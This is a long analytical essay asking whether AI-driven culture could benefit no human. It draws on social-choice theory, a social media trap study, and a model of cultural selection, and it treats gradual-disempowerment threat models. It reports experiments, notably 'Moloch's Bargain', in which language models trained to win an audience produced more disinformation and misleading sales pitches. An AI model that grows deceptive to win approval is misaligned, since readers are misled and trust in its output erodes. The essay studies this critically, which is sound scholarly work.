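Sornette and colleagues also object to talk of "humanity's best interests". They imagine AI systems that enrich the top 0.01% of wealth holders while worsening pollution and entrenching poverty. They say whether this is good or bad depends entirely on whose welfare one considers. In support, they cite a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s.

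A small example shows the kind of problem Arrow had in mind. Suppose that three friends, Ann, Bo and Cy, have to choose one kind of entertainment for the evening:

- Ann prefers live music to a film, and a film to an AI feed.
- Bo prefers a film to an AI feed, and an AI feed to live music.
- Cy prefers an AI feed to live music, and live music to a film.

Among Ann, Bo and Cy, a majority prefers live music to a film (Ann and Cy), a film to the feed (Ann and Bo), and the feed to live music (Bo and Cy), so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

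Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow any preference that everyone shares, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know which culture is best for humanity as a whole. It matters much less for the claim that a culture benefits nobody, because we can check that claim person by person. If everyone is worse off, we don't need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and Arrow's conditions require the collective ranking to follow a unanimous preference. But the claim is hard to establish, because a single person who benefits would refute it.

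### Better off than what?

Suppose that two video platforms, Alpha and Beta, both run AI-made feeds and each earn $8 billion a year. If Alpha alone gave up its feed, some of its viewers would leave for Beta and it would earn $6 billion. If both gave up their feeds, each would earn $10 billion. Five years ago, before either had a feed, each earned $7 billion. Whether Alpha benefits depends on the baseline:

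| Baseline | Alpha's earnings in that case | Result at today's $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Beta keeps its feed and Alpha drops its own | $6 billion | Alpha gains $2 billion |
| Both drop their feeds under an agreement | $10 billion | Alpha loses $2 billion |
| Five years ago | $7 billion | Alpha gains $1 billion |

All three results are correct, but they answer different questions. Holding Beta's conduct fixed gives Alpha's marginal benefit, which helps predict what Alpha will do on its own. The comparison with an agreement shows whether Alpha has a reason to support a rule that binds both platforms. The comparison with the past shows that Alpha has grown richer, but the feeds may not be the cause, since the number of viewers and the price of advertising could also have changed.

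Whole societies are also hard to compare with their past. Sornette and colleagues accept that many people today would prefer their own circumstances to those of most past eras, but stress that the gains have been uneven and reversible.

Kulveit and colleagues sometimes use what people could have had as yet another baseline. They describe an economy in which people live no worse than they do now but have lost the ability to direct resources towards their own ends, and they call this an enormous loss of human potential. Similarly, in the milder outcome they describe for culture, people might have more and better art than ever but lose much of their ability to steer culture. Many of them would be beneficiaries compared with the past. A reader who overlooks the change of baseline could easily think the paper predicts misery in both cases.

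### Three strengths of "no human beneficiary"

The weakest version of the claim that a culture serves nobody is that people could coordinate on an alternative that would leave some of them better off and nobody worse off. The feeds could fit this description even though the companies behind them make billions, provided that Alpha and Beta's owners, the viewers and everyone else would do at least as well without the feeds, and some would do better.

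A test of whether a culture serves someone has to compare it with the same alternative for everybody. Almost anyone would be richer under some imaginable arrangement, such as one in which everyone else sent him money. If the alternative could differ from person to person, almost no culture would count as having a beneficiary.

The alternative should also exclude buyouts. Suppose a feed earns its owner $1 million, while its viewers lose sleep they value at $5 million. If the viewers paid the owner $2 million to close it, everyone would be better off, including the owner. Yet the owner plainly benefits from the feed, much as Adorno and Horkheimer would expect. The weak claim therefore covers changes in how people make, spread and choose culture, but not payments to those who profit from the present arrangement.

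The middle version is that nobody gains on net, because the culture harms each person at least as much as it may benefit them. An executive might earn a bonus from a feed and still lose overall if it ruins his children's schooling and his own sleep. This version weighs benefits and harms within one person's life, so it doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's losses. The baseline is life without the pattern in question. Since nobody lives without any culture, a claim about AI-run culture as a whole would need to name a replacement, such as the human-run culture that came before.

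Suppose a pattern leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. If people can still agree to give it up, the weak claim is true of it as well. If they no longer can, perhaps because it is run by AI systems that nobody can switch off, there may be no feasible alternative. In that case the weak claim would be false, even though the situation would be worse.

The strongest version of the claim is that nobody gains anything, not even a wage or a minute's amusement. Very few cultural patterns would qualify, since even a chain letter may bring a moment's relief to the person who forwards it. The extreme outcome in which culture operates mainly for and between AI systems comes closest, but the claim would be false if even one shareholder received a dividend from it. A platform's profits likewise refute the strongest version of the claim about its feed, though the weakest version could still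 be true.

### Memes, institutions and AI systems

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked who benefits from customs and ideas, and answered that it may be the ideas themselves. He was developing the biologist Richard Dawkins's notion of a meme, a piece of culture that spreads by copying. In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), Dennett compares some ideas to the lancet fluke, a parasite that gets into an ant's brain and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass. The climb does the ant no good, but a sheep or cow may then eat the ant, and the fluke can reproduce only inside such an animal.

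Dennett's comparison is a useful warning against assuming that every lasting custom must have helped the people who kept it. But although a meme can help explain why a culture persists, it is not a beneficiary of that culture, because having more copies cannot make it better or worse off. Even creatures with feelings can multiply without faring well. There are more than twenty billion chickens, for example, and many of them live in misery.

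Institutions are harder to classify, because people often speak of what a company wants or what capitalism needs. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think attributing needs to capitalism is as mistaken as attributing them to the air. But they accept that a group can behave in a goal-directed way, correcting its course after setbacks and reaching the same end by different means. A ministry that defends its budget under every government may fit that description, but it doesn't follow that anything is good or bad for the ministry itself. If its budget grows without making any official, citizen or supplier better off, nobody has benefited.

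In practice, somebody usually draws a salary or a dividend from producing culture. But Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems could effectively own themselves. Such a system might run a profitable media business with no human owner to receive the profits.

It would then matter whether the AI system could itself be better or worse off, which nobody yet knows. If it could, a culture that harmed every human might still have beneficiaries. If it couldn't, the profits would benefit nobody unless they eventually reached a person or an animal.

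Kulveit and colleagues think selection by AI might favour "general benefit to AI systems". This could simply mean more users, computing power or copies, which the systems could gain without having any welfare. Even if they did have welfare, it might not rise with their numbers. In animals, welfare and numbers are often connected, since an animal that enjoys eating is more likely to stay fed and reproduce. But developers select AI systems for performance and sales, and there is no obvious reason why a system that sold well would also have a good life.

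## Whether a culture can benefit no one

Keeping a culture going takes effort, and people seldom go to trouble for nothing, so it may seem obvious that every lasting culture benefits someone. The argument that a culture could benefit no one has four premises:

1. Cultural variants spread because people or machines copy them, whether or not the copying does anyone good.
2. Human welfare limits what spreads only through particular channels.
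3. Those channels can weaken.
4. A variant can persist without anyone gaining from it.

Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* illustrates the first premise with Black Forest cake. Bakers make many versions of it, and some spread because they taste better or use local ingredients. Since Instagram appeared, cakes that photograph well may have had an advantage too, so a dry but photogenic cake could displace a tastier one.

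He also points out that no cake recipe is millions of words long or fatal to the cook. People couldn't remember a recipe that long, and a cook killed by a recipe couldn't pass it on. Human memory, attention and survival have always limited which ideas could spread, so these limits are easy to overlook.

But these limits protect people only when harm appears quickly and people can tell what caused it. Cooks will drop a recipe that makes them ill the same evening, but they may keep one that harms them after thirty years, or one whose harm they blame on something else. In the early nineteenth century, some British confectioners coloured sweets with compounds of lead and copper. Children kept eating them because the sweets tasted fine and the damage was usually slow.

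Kulveit illustrates a weakening limit with a pizza recipe. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to the sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, an idea taken from an eleven-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. People noticed the mistake quickly, and few are likely to have eaten the pizza. But the recipe kept circulating for a while, even though hardly any cooks wanted it.

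For the fourth premise, suppose a man writes a program that posts horoscopes he knows to be nonsense, and then dies. A standing order keeps paying the hosting company, so the program keeps posting until the money runs out. Readers waste a little time, and the man can no longer benefit.

If all four premises are true, a culture that benefits nobody is possible, but the argument doesn't show how likely one is. The horoscope example also has a problem, because the hosting company still benefits by collecting its fee.

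### Two platforms and a chip supplier

An invented example shows how a culture could harm even the people who own it. Suppose that two video platforms, Gamma and Delta, must each choose whether to limit AI-made videos or flood their feeds with them. Their yearly earnings, in millions of dollars, depend on both choices:

| | Delta limits | Delta floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamma limits** | Gamma 10, Delta 10 | Gamma 4, Delta 12 |
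| **Gamma floods** | Gamma 12, Delta 4 | Gamma 6, Delta 6 |

If Delta limits AI-made videos, Gamma earns $12 million by flooding and $10 million by limiting. If Delta floods, Gamma earns $6 million by flooding and $4 million by limiting. Gamma's owner gains $2 million by flooding in either case, and so does Delta's. In this prisoner's dilemma, both flood, and each earns $6 million instead of the $10 million it would earn if both limited the videos.

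Suppose also that viewers enjoy the flooded feeds less, and that the people who used to make videos lose work. Then nobody is better off than they would be if both platforms had limited AI-made videos. Each owner could explain exactly why both are losing money and still flood the feed the next day. A reporter who read Gamma's accounts might think its owner benefits, since the accounts would show $6 million from a feed full of AI-made videos.

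If a chip supplier makes a profit of $1 million from each platform that floods, it makes $2 million more when both flood than when both limit AI-made videos. (The platforms' earnings in the table already account for what they pay the supplier.) The flood still costs the two platforms $8 million between them, but the claim that nobody benefits is now false, because the supplier's owners are better off. They also have a reason to oppose any limit.

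The supplier's gain doesn't explain the flood, though. Given the earnings in the table, Gamma and Delta would flood their feeds even if the supplier made no profit.

People can earn money from something without being better off because of it, so the fact that somebody usually makes money, in this example or any other, doesn't show that anybody benefits. Suppose an editor earns $50,000 a year checking AI-made clips, and would have earned the same editing films, which she likes just as much. She is no better off because of the flood of clips. Neither is the chip supplier if it could have sold the same chips to hospitals for the same price, or if competitors force it to sell at a price that barely covers its costs.

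Beneficiaries are people, and one person may own parts of several firms. Someone with 1% of both platforms and 1% of the supplier would lose $80,000 a year on the platforms and gain $20,000 on the supplier, a net loss of $60,000. But a single shareholder who owned only the supplier would refute the claim that no one benefits. A real economy will nearly always have a shareholder like that, or an engineer with a rare skill or a landowner next to a power station who also gains. The objection therefore defeats most real examples, though a culture without a beneficiary is still possible.

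### Why people keep using what they would rather not have

The example assumed that viewers keep watching feeds that leave them worse off. Economists usually assume the opposite, that people who freely choose a product benefit from it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students in the summer of 2023. The *American Economic Review* published the final article in 2025. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, whom they asked about giving up the app for four weeks in three different situations. The average answers were:

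| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user leaves after other participating students at the university get a paid offer to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. They said that a computer would draw an amount of money, and that they would pay a selected student that amount to leave only if he had said he would accept less. A student who exaggerated his price could not raise the payment, and might miss an offer he would have accepted.

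Bursztyn and colleagues compare two measures of an app's value to a user. Her individual consumer surplus is how much better off she is using the app than going without it while others keep using it. Her product market surplus is how much better off she is than if nobody used it. She is in a trap if her individual surplus is positive and her market surplus is negative.

Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if the app doesn't exist, −2 if she uses it along with everyone else, and −5 if she is the only one without it. She gains 3 by using the app, so she uses it, but she is still 2 worse off than if it had never existed. The same arithmetic applied to the TikTok averages suggests that being left out for four weeks typically costs someone about $79, compared with everyone leaving.

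The averages hide wide disagreement among users. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave, so a majority of the Instagram users were not in a trap by this measure. When the researchers asked directly whether users would prefer a world without the app, the order reversed, with 33% saying yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but even the lowest, a third, is a large share of users to prefer a world without an app they use.

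The third situation was also hypothetical in practice. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, which never happened. On average, participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this happening at 45%. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love an app are presumably less willing to join a study that might take it away. However, 39% of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

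To check whether students just disliked technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users valued the existence of those apps, and only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them, according to *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026). The brief also reports that fear of missing out was the main reason people gave for staying on the social platforms, named by 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users. Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid for others to leave it, which suggests that the app makes some non-users worse off.

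Similar traps may exist elsewhere. In a survey of American consumers reported in an earlier draft (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023), 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The respondents had no money at stake, so their answers are weaker evidence than the payments.

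These findings answer the objection that people would stop using something they didn't want. Many would like to stop together but are unwilling to stop alone. A voluntary pact might not hold either, since about 70% of users on each platform still wanted to be paid to leave even when many of their fellow students might be leaving too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy being among the few who still have access.

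But TikTok does benefit some people. Its owners make money, and two-fifths of the users in the study would not have paid to get rid of it. The trap also depends on other people, so it may be weaker for AI-made culture. A student who leaves Instagram misses her friends' parties, but she would lose no contact with friends by leaving a feed of clips that software made for her alone. Something else, such as habit, would have to keep her watching.

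### Self-defeating conduct without a deceiver

The philosopher Joseph Heath makes a more general version of this argument in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior* (2000). Marx and his followers thought people help to maintain institutions that oppress them because of ideology, meaning false or irrational beliefs. Heath replies that rational people can act together in ways that harm them all, and can rationally carry on after someone has pointed this out. Heath thinks this explanation has a practical advantage, since critics who call people irrational tend to insult the people they want to help.

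In *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, Barrett (2023) quotes Heath's central point that recognising a bad outcome "does not change the incentives that each individual has" to contribute to it. Telling Gamma's owner about the prisoner's dilemma would not raise what Gamma would earn if it alone limited AI-made videos.

In *The Rebel Sell*, Heath and Potter (2002) apply similar reasoning to consumer culture. They ask why people who say they hate consumerism can't stop shopping, and answer, roughly, that shoppers compete with one another to stand out. This offers another explanation of Marcuse's false needs. A man who works overtime to replace a car that still runs may be doing so because his neighbours' new cars make his look shabby. Next year the neighbours will work overtime for the same reason. They all lose free time, and none of them has the best car for long.

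This explanation works whether or not a ruling class gains. Car-makers sell more cars when neighbours compete, and the oppressive practices Heath mainly discusses usually benefit someone. His argument weakens only the inference that if people keep doing something that harms them, somebody must be deceiving them for profit.

Barrett thinks that Heath goes too far in treating most oppressive practices this way, because false beliefs can create a dilemma. In one of his examples, the police lie to two arrested friends, convincing each that the other is an enemy. While they believe the lie, each will betray the other no matter what the other does. Once they learn the truth, each will keep quiet if assured that the other will too.

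The two platforms could be in the same position. Suppose a platform flooding alone would actually earn 9 rather than 12, because viewers dislike the flood more than the owners think. Each owner would then prefer to limit AI-made videos as long as the other did. If they found this out, they could end the flood with an ordinary agreement that neither would want to break. *Ideology vs. Collective Action*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, argues that one has to decide case by case whether false beliefs or coordination failures better explain why oppression persists, which seems right for culture too.

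Foot-binding in China may be a real case of people escaping such a trap. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families bound their daughters' feet because they feared that nobody would marry the girls otherwise. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family could then stop without ruining its daughter's prospects. But families may also have benefited from the custom. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in 2017 that it kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that their families used or sold what they made.

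### The Xhosa cattle-killing

A culture that harms everyone who takes part in it might seem bound to die out with them. Kulveit's main example is a belief that came close to doing this. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, had a vision and said that if her people slaughtered their herds and got rid of their grain, the dead would return with healthier animals and expel the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more plausible. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death.

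Some people outside the community gained from this. *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), by the historian J. B. Peires, describes how Sir George Grey, the governor of the neighbouring Cape Colony, used the famine. Tens of thousands of starving Xhosa went to work in the colony, many of them on white settlers' farms, and Grey gave settlers much of the land the Xhosa had left behind. Peires also reports that Grey's administration shut down a private charity that fed the hungry, because free food made people less likely to sign labour contracts.

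The cattle-killing therefore doesn't support any of the three versions of the claim that a culture can benefit no human. Settlers who received farms gained a great deal and would have been worse off if the Xhosa had kept their cattle. The prophecy does show that a belief can spread widely while ruining most of the people who hold it.

Many Xhosa later concluded that Grey had planned the cattle-killing. Their suspicion is understandable, but Peires rejects it, and the colony's gains are poor evidence for it. Most of those gains came after the cattle were dead, so they can't explain why people had believed Nongqawuse.

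The episode also differs from the platforms' race because the believers thought killing their cattle would save them. Kulveit remarks that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted for it. A rule that bound everyone would rescue Gamma and Delta, but among the Xhosa it could have made the famine worse. According to Peires, believers did demand that everyone join in, and when the dead failed to rise, the believers blamed the people who had kept their cattle.

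Kulveit is more interested in how the belief ended. He argues that ideas that kill their carriers stop spreading, much as Ebola spreads poorly because it kills too many of its hosts too quickly. He says that the belief "died with the community that it destroyed". This is an overstatement, since there are now more than nine million Xhosa, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. The prophecy had also failed, which gave the survivors a simpler reason to give it up. People often abandon a harmful idea because they see what it does, long before it has harmed everyone it could.

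The comparison with disease also suggests how a harmful culture can last, since the death of carriers removes only the most destructive variants. COVID killed millions of people and still spread very well because most people who caught it survived. Similarly, people who are made somewhat poorer or lonelier all their lives by a custom can still teach it to their children.

Kulveit fears that AI could remove even this limit. A virus that lives mainly in one species and occasionally infects another can kill the second species without hurting its own spread. A culture that spread mainly among AI systems could likewise persist whatever it did to people. The reader who mentioned the nine million Xhosa objected that the same argument would apply to them, since most of the world's ideas spread without their help, yet nobody expects those ideas to evolve towards destroying them.

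The objection is a good one, because removing a limit on harm doesn't create pressure to do harm. Something else would have to push culture toward harm, such as competition for resources that people need. Kulveit himself thinks that ideas like the Xhosa prophecy, which lead people straight to ruin, are a less likely danger than ideas that persuade people to put a lot of resources into spreading those same ideas through AI. In that case, the firms that receive the resources might well profit, at least for a time.

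### Which version of the claim survives

The strongest version of the claim, that nobody gains anything, is false even of the flooded feeds, since they would make somebody laugh. It could be true only of a culture that AI systems kept going among themselves, with no human owner or supplier profiting.

The middle version, in which nobody gains on net, is true of the invented platforms until the chip supplier appears. It could become true again if the harm eventually reached the supplier's owners. Suppose they make $2 million a year for ten years, then lose their company and their savings because of the culture they helped to spread. Over their lifetimes, they would have lost more than they gained. For the extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the harm would have to outweigh the gains of everyone who profits along the way. This is possible, but neither social media nor the cattle-killing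 comes close to being an example.

The weakest version of the claim is the easiest to defend. It can be true even if a supplier profits, because there may be an alternative that helps others and costs the supplier nothing. Suppose Gamma and Delta could agree to limit AI-made videos and use the same chips to translate human-made films, and new foreign viewers brought in enough money to pay for the chips. Each platform would earn 10, the supplier would still make its $2 million, and the original viewers would have better feeds. This would not be a disguised buyout, because the platforms would get their money's worth from the chips.

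Finding such an alternative for a whole society would be much harder, because some firm might sell only software for making AI videos, and some viewers might prefer having so many of them. The weakest version is easier to defend when it covers only a named group, such as the owners of competing platforms.

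## How AI could detach cultural selection from human welfare

The invented platforms Gamma and Delta leave their viewers worse off, but they still need viewers. They would need viewers less if AI systems made culture, passed it on and chose it themselves.

### How people limit harmful culture

A practice spreads only if people like it enough to copy it. Kulveit and colleagues say it may appeal to people because it is useful, stirs their feelings or exploits a bias in their thinking. It must also leave enough people alive and willing to pass it on.

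Competition between communities also limits harmful customs. Suppose one of two neighbouring villages adopts a custom of feuding that kills a tenth of its young men. Each family has a reason to feud, because a family that never takes revenge looks weak. But the other village now has more men to farm and fight, and if it takes over the feuding village's land, the custom may disappear.

Competition between groups works slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that it would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a custom that helps a group. It also favours strong groups whether or not their members live well. For example, a kingdom that conscripts every boy at twelve may conquer a happier neighbour. People's protection from a harmful video feed must therefore come mostly from noticing the harm and turning away, or from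 parents, critics and moderators who notice it for them.

### AI as maker, carrier and audience

When a grandmother tells her grandchildren about a flood, she makes a new version of the story, which the children hear and later pass on. Printing changed how stories spread, but they still needed readers, and readers didn't recommend stories they found dull. Kulveit and colleagues call AI the first technology that could gradually replace people in all these roles. One AI system might write a story, another summarise it, and a third use the summary to decide what to recommend.

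They expect people to want much of this. Companies can make AI companions that seem to have unlimited patience and affection, which few human friends have. AI-made songs and stories are cheap, and software can tailor them to one person. Once a lot of conversation passes through AI systems, people who avoid them will also be at a disadvantage, much like people who go to court without a lawyer. Sahoo worries most about AI companions, therapists and debating partners, because people work out their values partly by talking to each other.

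Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to favour culture that they can easily understand and transmit, but such culture need not be bad for people. For example, software can check or convert a recipe that gives grams and minutes more easily than one that tells the cook to wait "until it smells right". If the more precise recipes took over, cooks might lose some skill, but they would still eat well.

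Speed is a separate danger, even if people remain the only judges. A novelist might try three endings on her friends, while an AI system could test a thousand on readers overnight and find the one that best exploits a weakness they share. Societies took years to become wary of spam and addictive games. Kulveit and colleagues fear that new tricks will arrive faster than people can learn to resist them.

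Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome they describe to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. However, those cultures became marginal through conquest and forced schooling, not just because settlers' culture spread faster.

In the extreme case, culture might change too fast for people to follow, or networks of AI systems might use people as a resource in ideological battles that people barely understand. These fears are somewhat at odds. An ideology that runs on people's energy can last only if some of them stay alive and able to work, as was true of older ideologies. An ideology that spreads entirely among AI systems isn't bound by that limit, but it also doesn't depend on exploiting people.

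### A model with two variants

An invented model shows how AI copying could reverse the result of cultural selection. Variant A is good for people and variant B is bad for them. In each round, people copy A at a rate of 1.2 and B at a rate of 0.8, so 100 copies of A would leave 120 and 100 copies of B would leave 80. AI systems copy A at a rate of 0.9 and B at a rate of 1.3. If *s* is the share of copying that AI systems do, then:

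fitness = (1 − *s*) × human copying rate + *s* × AI copying rate

Fitness here is the number of copies that each copy leaves in the next round. It comes to 1.2 − 0.3*s* for A and 0.8 + 0.5*s* for B, and the two are equal when *s* is 0.5. Suppose that B starts as 1% of the culture:

| AI share of copying (*s*) | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | It dwindles |
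| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | It stays at 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.10 | It reaches half in about 61 rounds |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.20 | It reaches half in about 21 rounds |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | It reaches half in about 13 rounds |

At *s* = 0.6, A loses its majority while it is still growing. If A starts with 99 copies and B with one, each has about 330 after 61 rounds. To someone who counted only the copies of A, this would look like the milder outcome, with human-oriented culture doing better than ever. Once *s* passes two-thirds, the number of copies of A also falls. At *s* = 0.8, it has dropped from 99 to about 42 by the time B overtakes A.

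Shorter rounds give people less time to respond, though they don't change which variant wins. Suppose that *s* is 0.8 and people need ten years to recognise B's effect on them. If a round takes a year, B has reached about 9% of the culture by then, and people can still reverse the trend by taking back most of the copying. If a round takes a month, B has almost completely replaced A by then.

All this depends on the AI copying rates, which are made up. If AI systems instead copied A at a rate of 1.3 and B at 0.9, B could never overtake A, however much of the copying they did. So even if AI systems do most of the copying, what is bad for people will overtake what is good for them only if AI systems tend to copy it more. Experiments would need to test whether they do.

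### The Price equation

A real culture has countless variants, and few are wholly good or bad. In 1970 the American geneticist George Price published an equation that can handle any number of them:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is a property of a variant, such as how much better or worse off it leaves its audience, and *w* is the number of copies it produces. A bar over a letter means the average across all variants, so Δz̄ is the change in average welfare from one round to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if the variants that spread most tend to be better for the audience, and negative if they tend to be worse. The last term, in which E also means an average, covers changes during copying, as when a parent makes a cruel story gentler in retelling it.

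Suppose each copy of A adds one unit to its audience's welfare, each copy of B subtracts one, and the culture is half A and half B. If people do all the copying, the covariance is +0.2 and average welfare rises by 0.2 in the next round. If AI systems do 80% of the copying, the covariance is −0.12 and average welfare falls by about 0.11.

One can do the same sum for owners by letting *z* stand for a variant's effect on all owners together. If copying itself changes nothing, the rival claims about whom culture serves require these signs:

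| Claim | Covariance for audiences | Covariance for owners |
|---|---|---|
| Culture increasingly serves the public | Positive | Either |
| Culture increasingly serves owners at the public's expense | Negative | Positive |
| Culture is moving away from everyone's interests | Negative | Negative |

Including all owners in *z* can change its sign. When Gamma floods its feed, its owner gains $2 million but Delta's owner loses $6 million, so owners as a group lose $4 million. A researcher who counted only what each platform gained from its own decision would therefore get the wrong sign.

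A negative sign also shows only the direction of change. Owners whose welfare is falling may stay better off for decades than they would have been without AI-made culture. And if the covariance is zero, selection has come loose from human welfare without pushing it either way. (A small covariance might also be luck, so a test would have to compare it with what random copying produces.)

The variants under selection can be whole AI models as well as songs or stories. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats models this way because companies copy, modify, keep and abandon them.

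Nobody seems to have measured these covariances for AI-made culture, and measuring them would be hard. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that claims about people losing their influence are still "very vague". He said that testing them requires defining what it means for a group to want something and saying what would have happened otherwise.

### What AI systems do to a text as they pass it on

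The last term of the Price equation is the easiest to study in a laboratory. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts along a chain, with each step starting from the previous step's output. The researchers told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 human-written texts, 1,800 chains in all, and used software to score the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

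They then looked for attractors, meaning scores that texts move towards wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts the final score as *a* + *b* × the initial score. If *b* is between −1 and 1, the predicted score settles at *a*/(1 − *b*) over repeated chains. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, a text that starts at 0.8 ends the first chain at 0.6 and the second at 0.5, and further chains bring it closer to 0.4. The pull is stronger when *b* is closer to zero.

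Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and scores quickly gathered near zero. Looser instructions also produced stronger attractors, so text changed more predictably when models continued it than when they rephrased it. Results from a single step could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

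The result on toxicity is mildly reassuring about harmful drift. Developers train models to avoid rude and dangerous text because people dislike it, and that training appeared to strengthen the tendency towards low toxicity. Human preferences can therefore affect how AI systems change a text long after people have stopped editing it. But the chains involved no selection, because each text had exactly one successor and didn't compete with other texts.

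AI systems also carry culture between people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemma 3 improved people's posts on contested topics, it shifted the opinions in them on every topic tested, towards support in every case except atheism. Someone who asks for better grammar may therefore publish a slightly different view from the one they typed. If millions of people use the same model, these shifts would add up instead of cancelling out. Whether anyone would be worse off depends on which views gain support.

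In *GlossoGen* (2026), AI agents invented languages, and agents that joined later learned some of them even when they couldn't have constructed them alone. This comes closer to a tradition that doesn't need humans to pass it on, although people set up the agents and paid for the computers.

### What AI systems choose

When an AI model chooses between texts, it takes part in cultural selection directly. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For both products and academic papers, the models mostly chose the AI-written descriptions. If shoppers' AI assistants do the same, sellers will have a reason to use AI-written descriptions, whether or not shoppers prefer them.

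*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the results, found no detectable extra preference among models for their own writing. If each model favoured its own writing, different models' preferences would pull in different directions. A shared taste matters more for culture, because the choices people delegate to different companies' models would all push the same way. But a taste for certain descriptions needn't harm anyone. It harms a shopper, for example, only if it leads a model to choose a worse blender.

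Groups of models can also settle on a choice that none of them favoured at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a language model. In each round, two agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15.

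Some letters won much more often than others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 initially picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third round they picked it about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history of wins and losses when the letters were swapped. M's lead grew in later rounds. Testing a single agent before its first game would not have revealed this bias.

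Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents that always used the losing letter it took to convert the rest. It took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. A small group could therefore sometimes change a convention among AI agents, for better or worse. The experiment shows how a harmful convention could become entrenched, but it gives no reason to expect one, because the choice of letter doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

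### Models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) does report harm. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on the messages that most of this audience preferred, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content before and after training.

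Training usually raised the models' win rates. After one form of training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the election task, disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. In the sales task, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

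El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which a model wins its audience by becoming less honest, but some of the results don't fit. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, yet disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under another form of training but won only 50.08% of comparisons, so the dishonesty gave them almost no advantage. Competition for an audience can apparently make messages worse for their readers, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the checker found no falsehood in most messages.

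In El and Zou's test, real people preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But they didn't buy the products or find out later that a description was false. A shopper who receives disappointing headphones may stop trusting the seller, which the simulated shoppers had no opportunity to do.

### Sydney and the self-spreading personas

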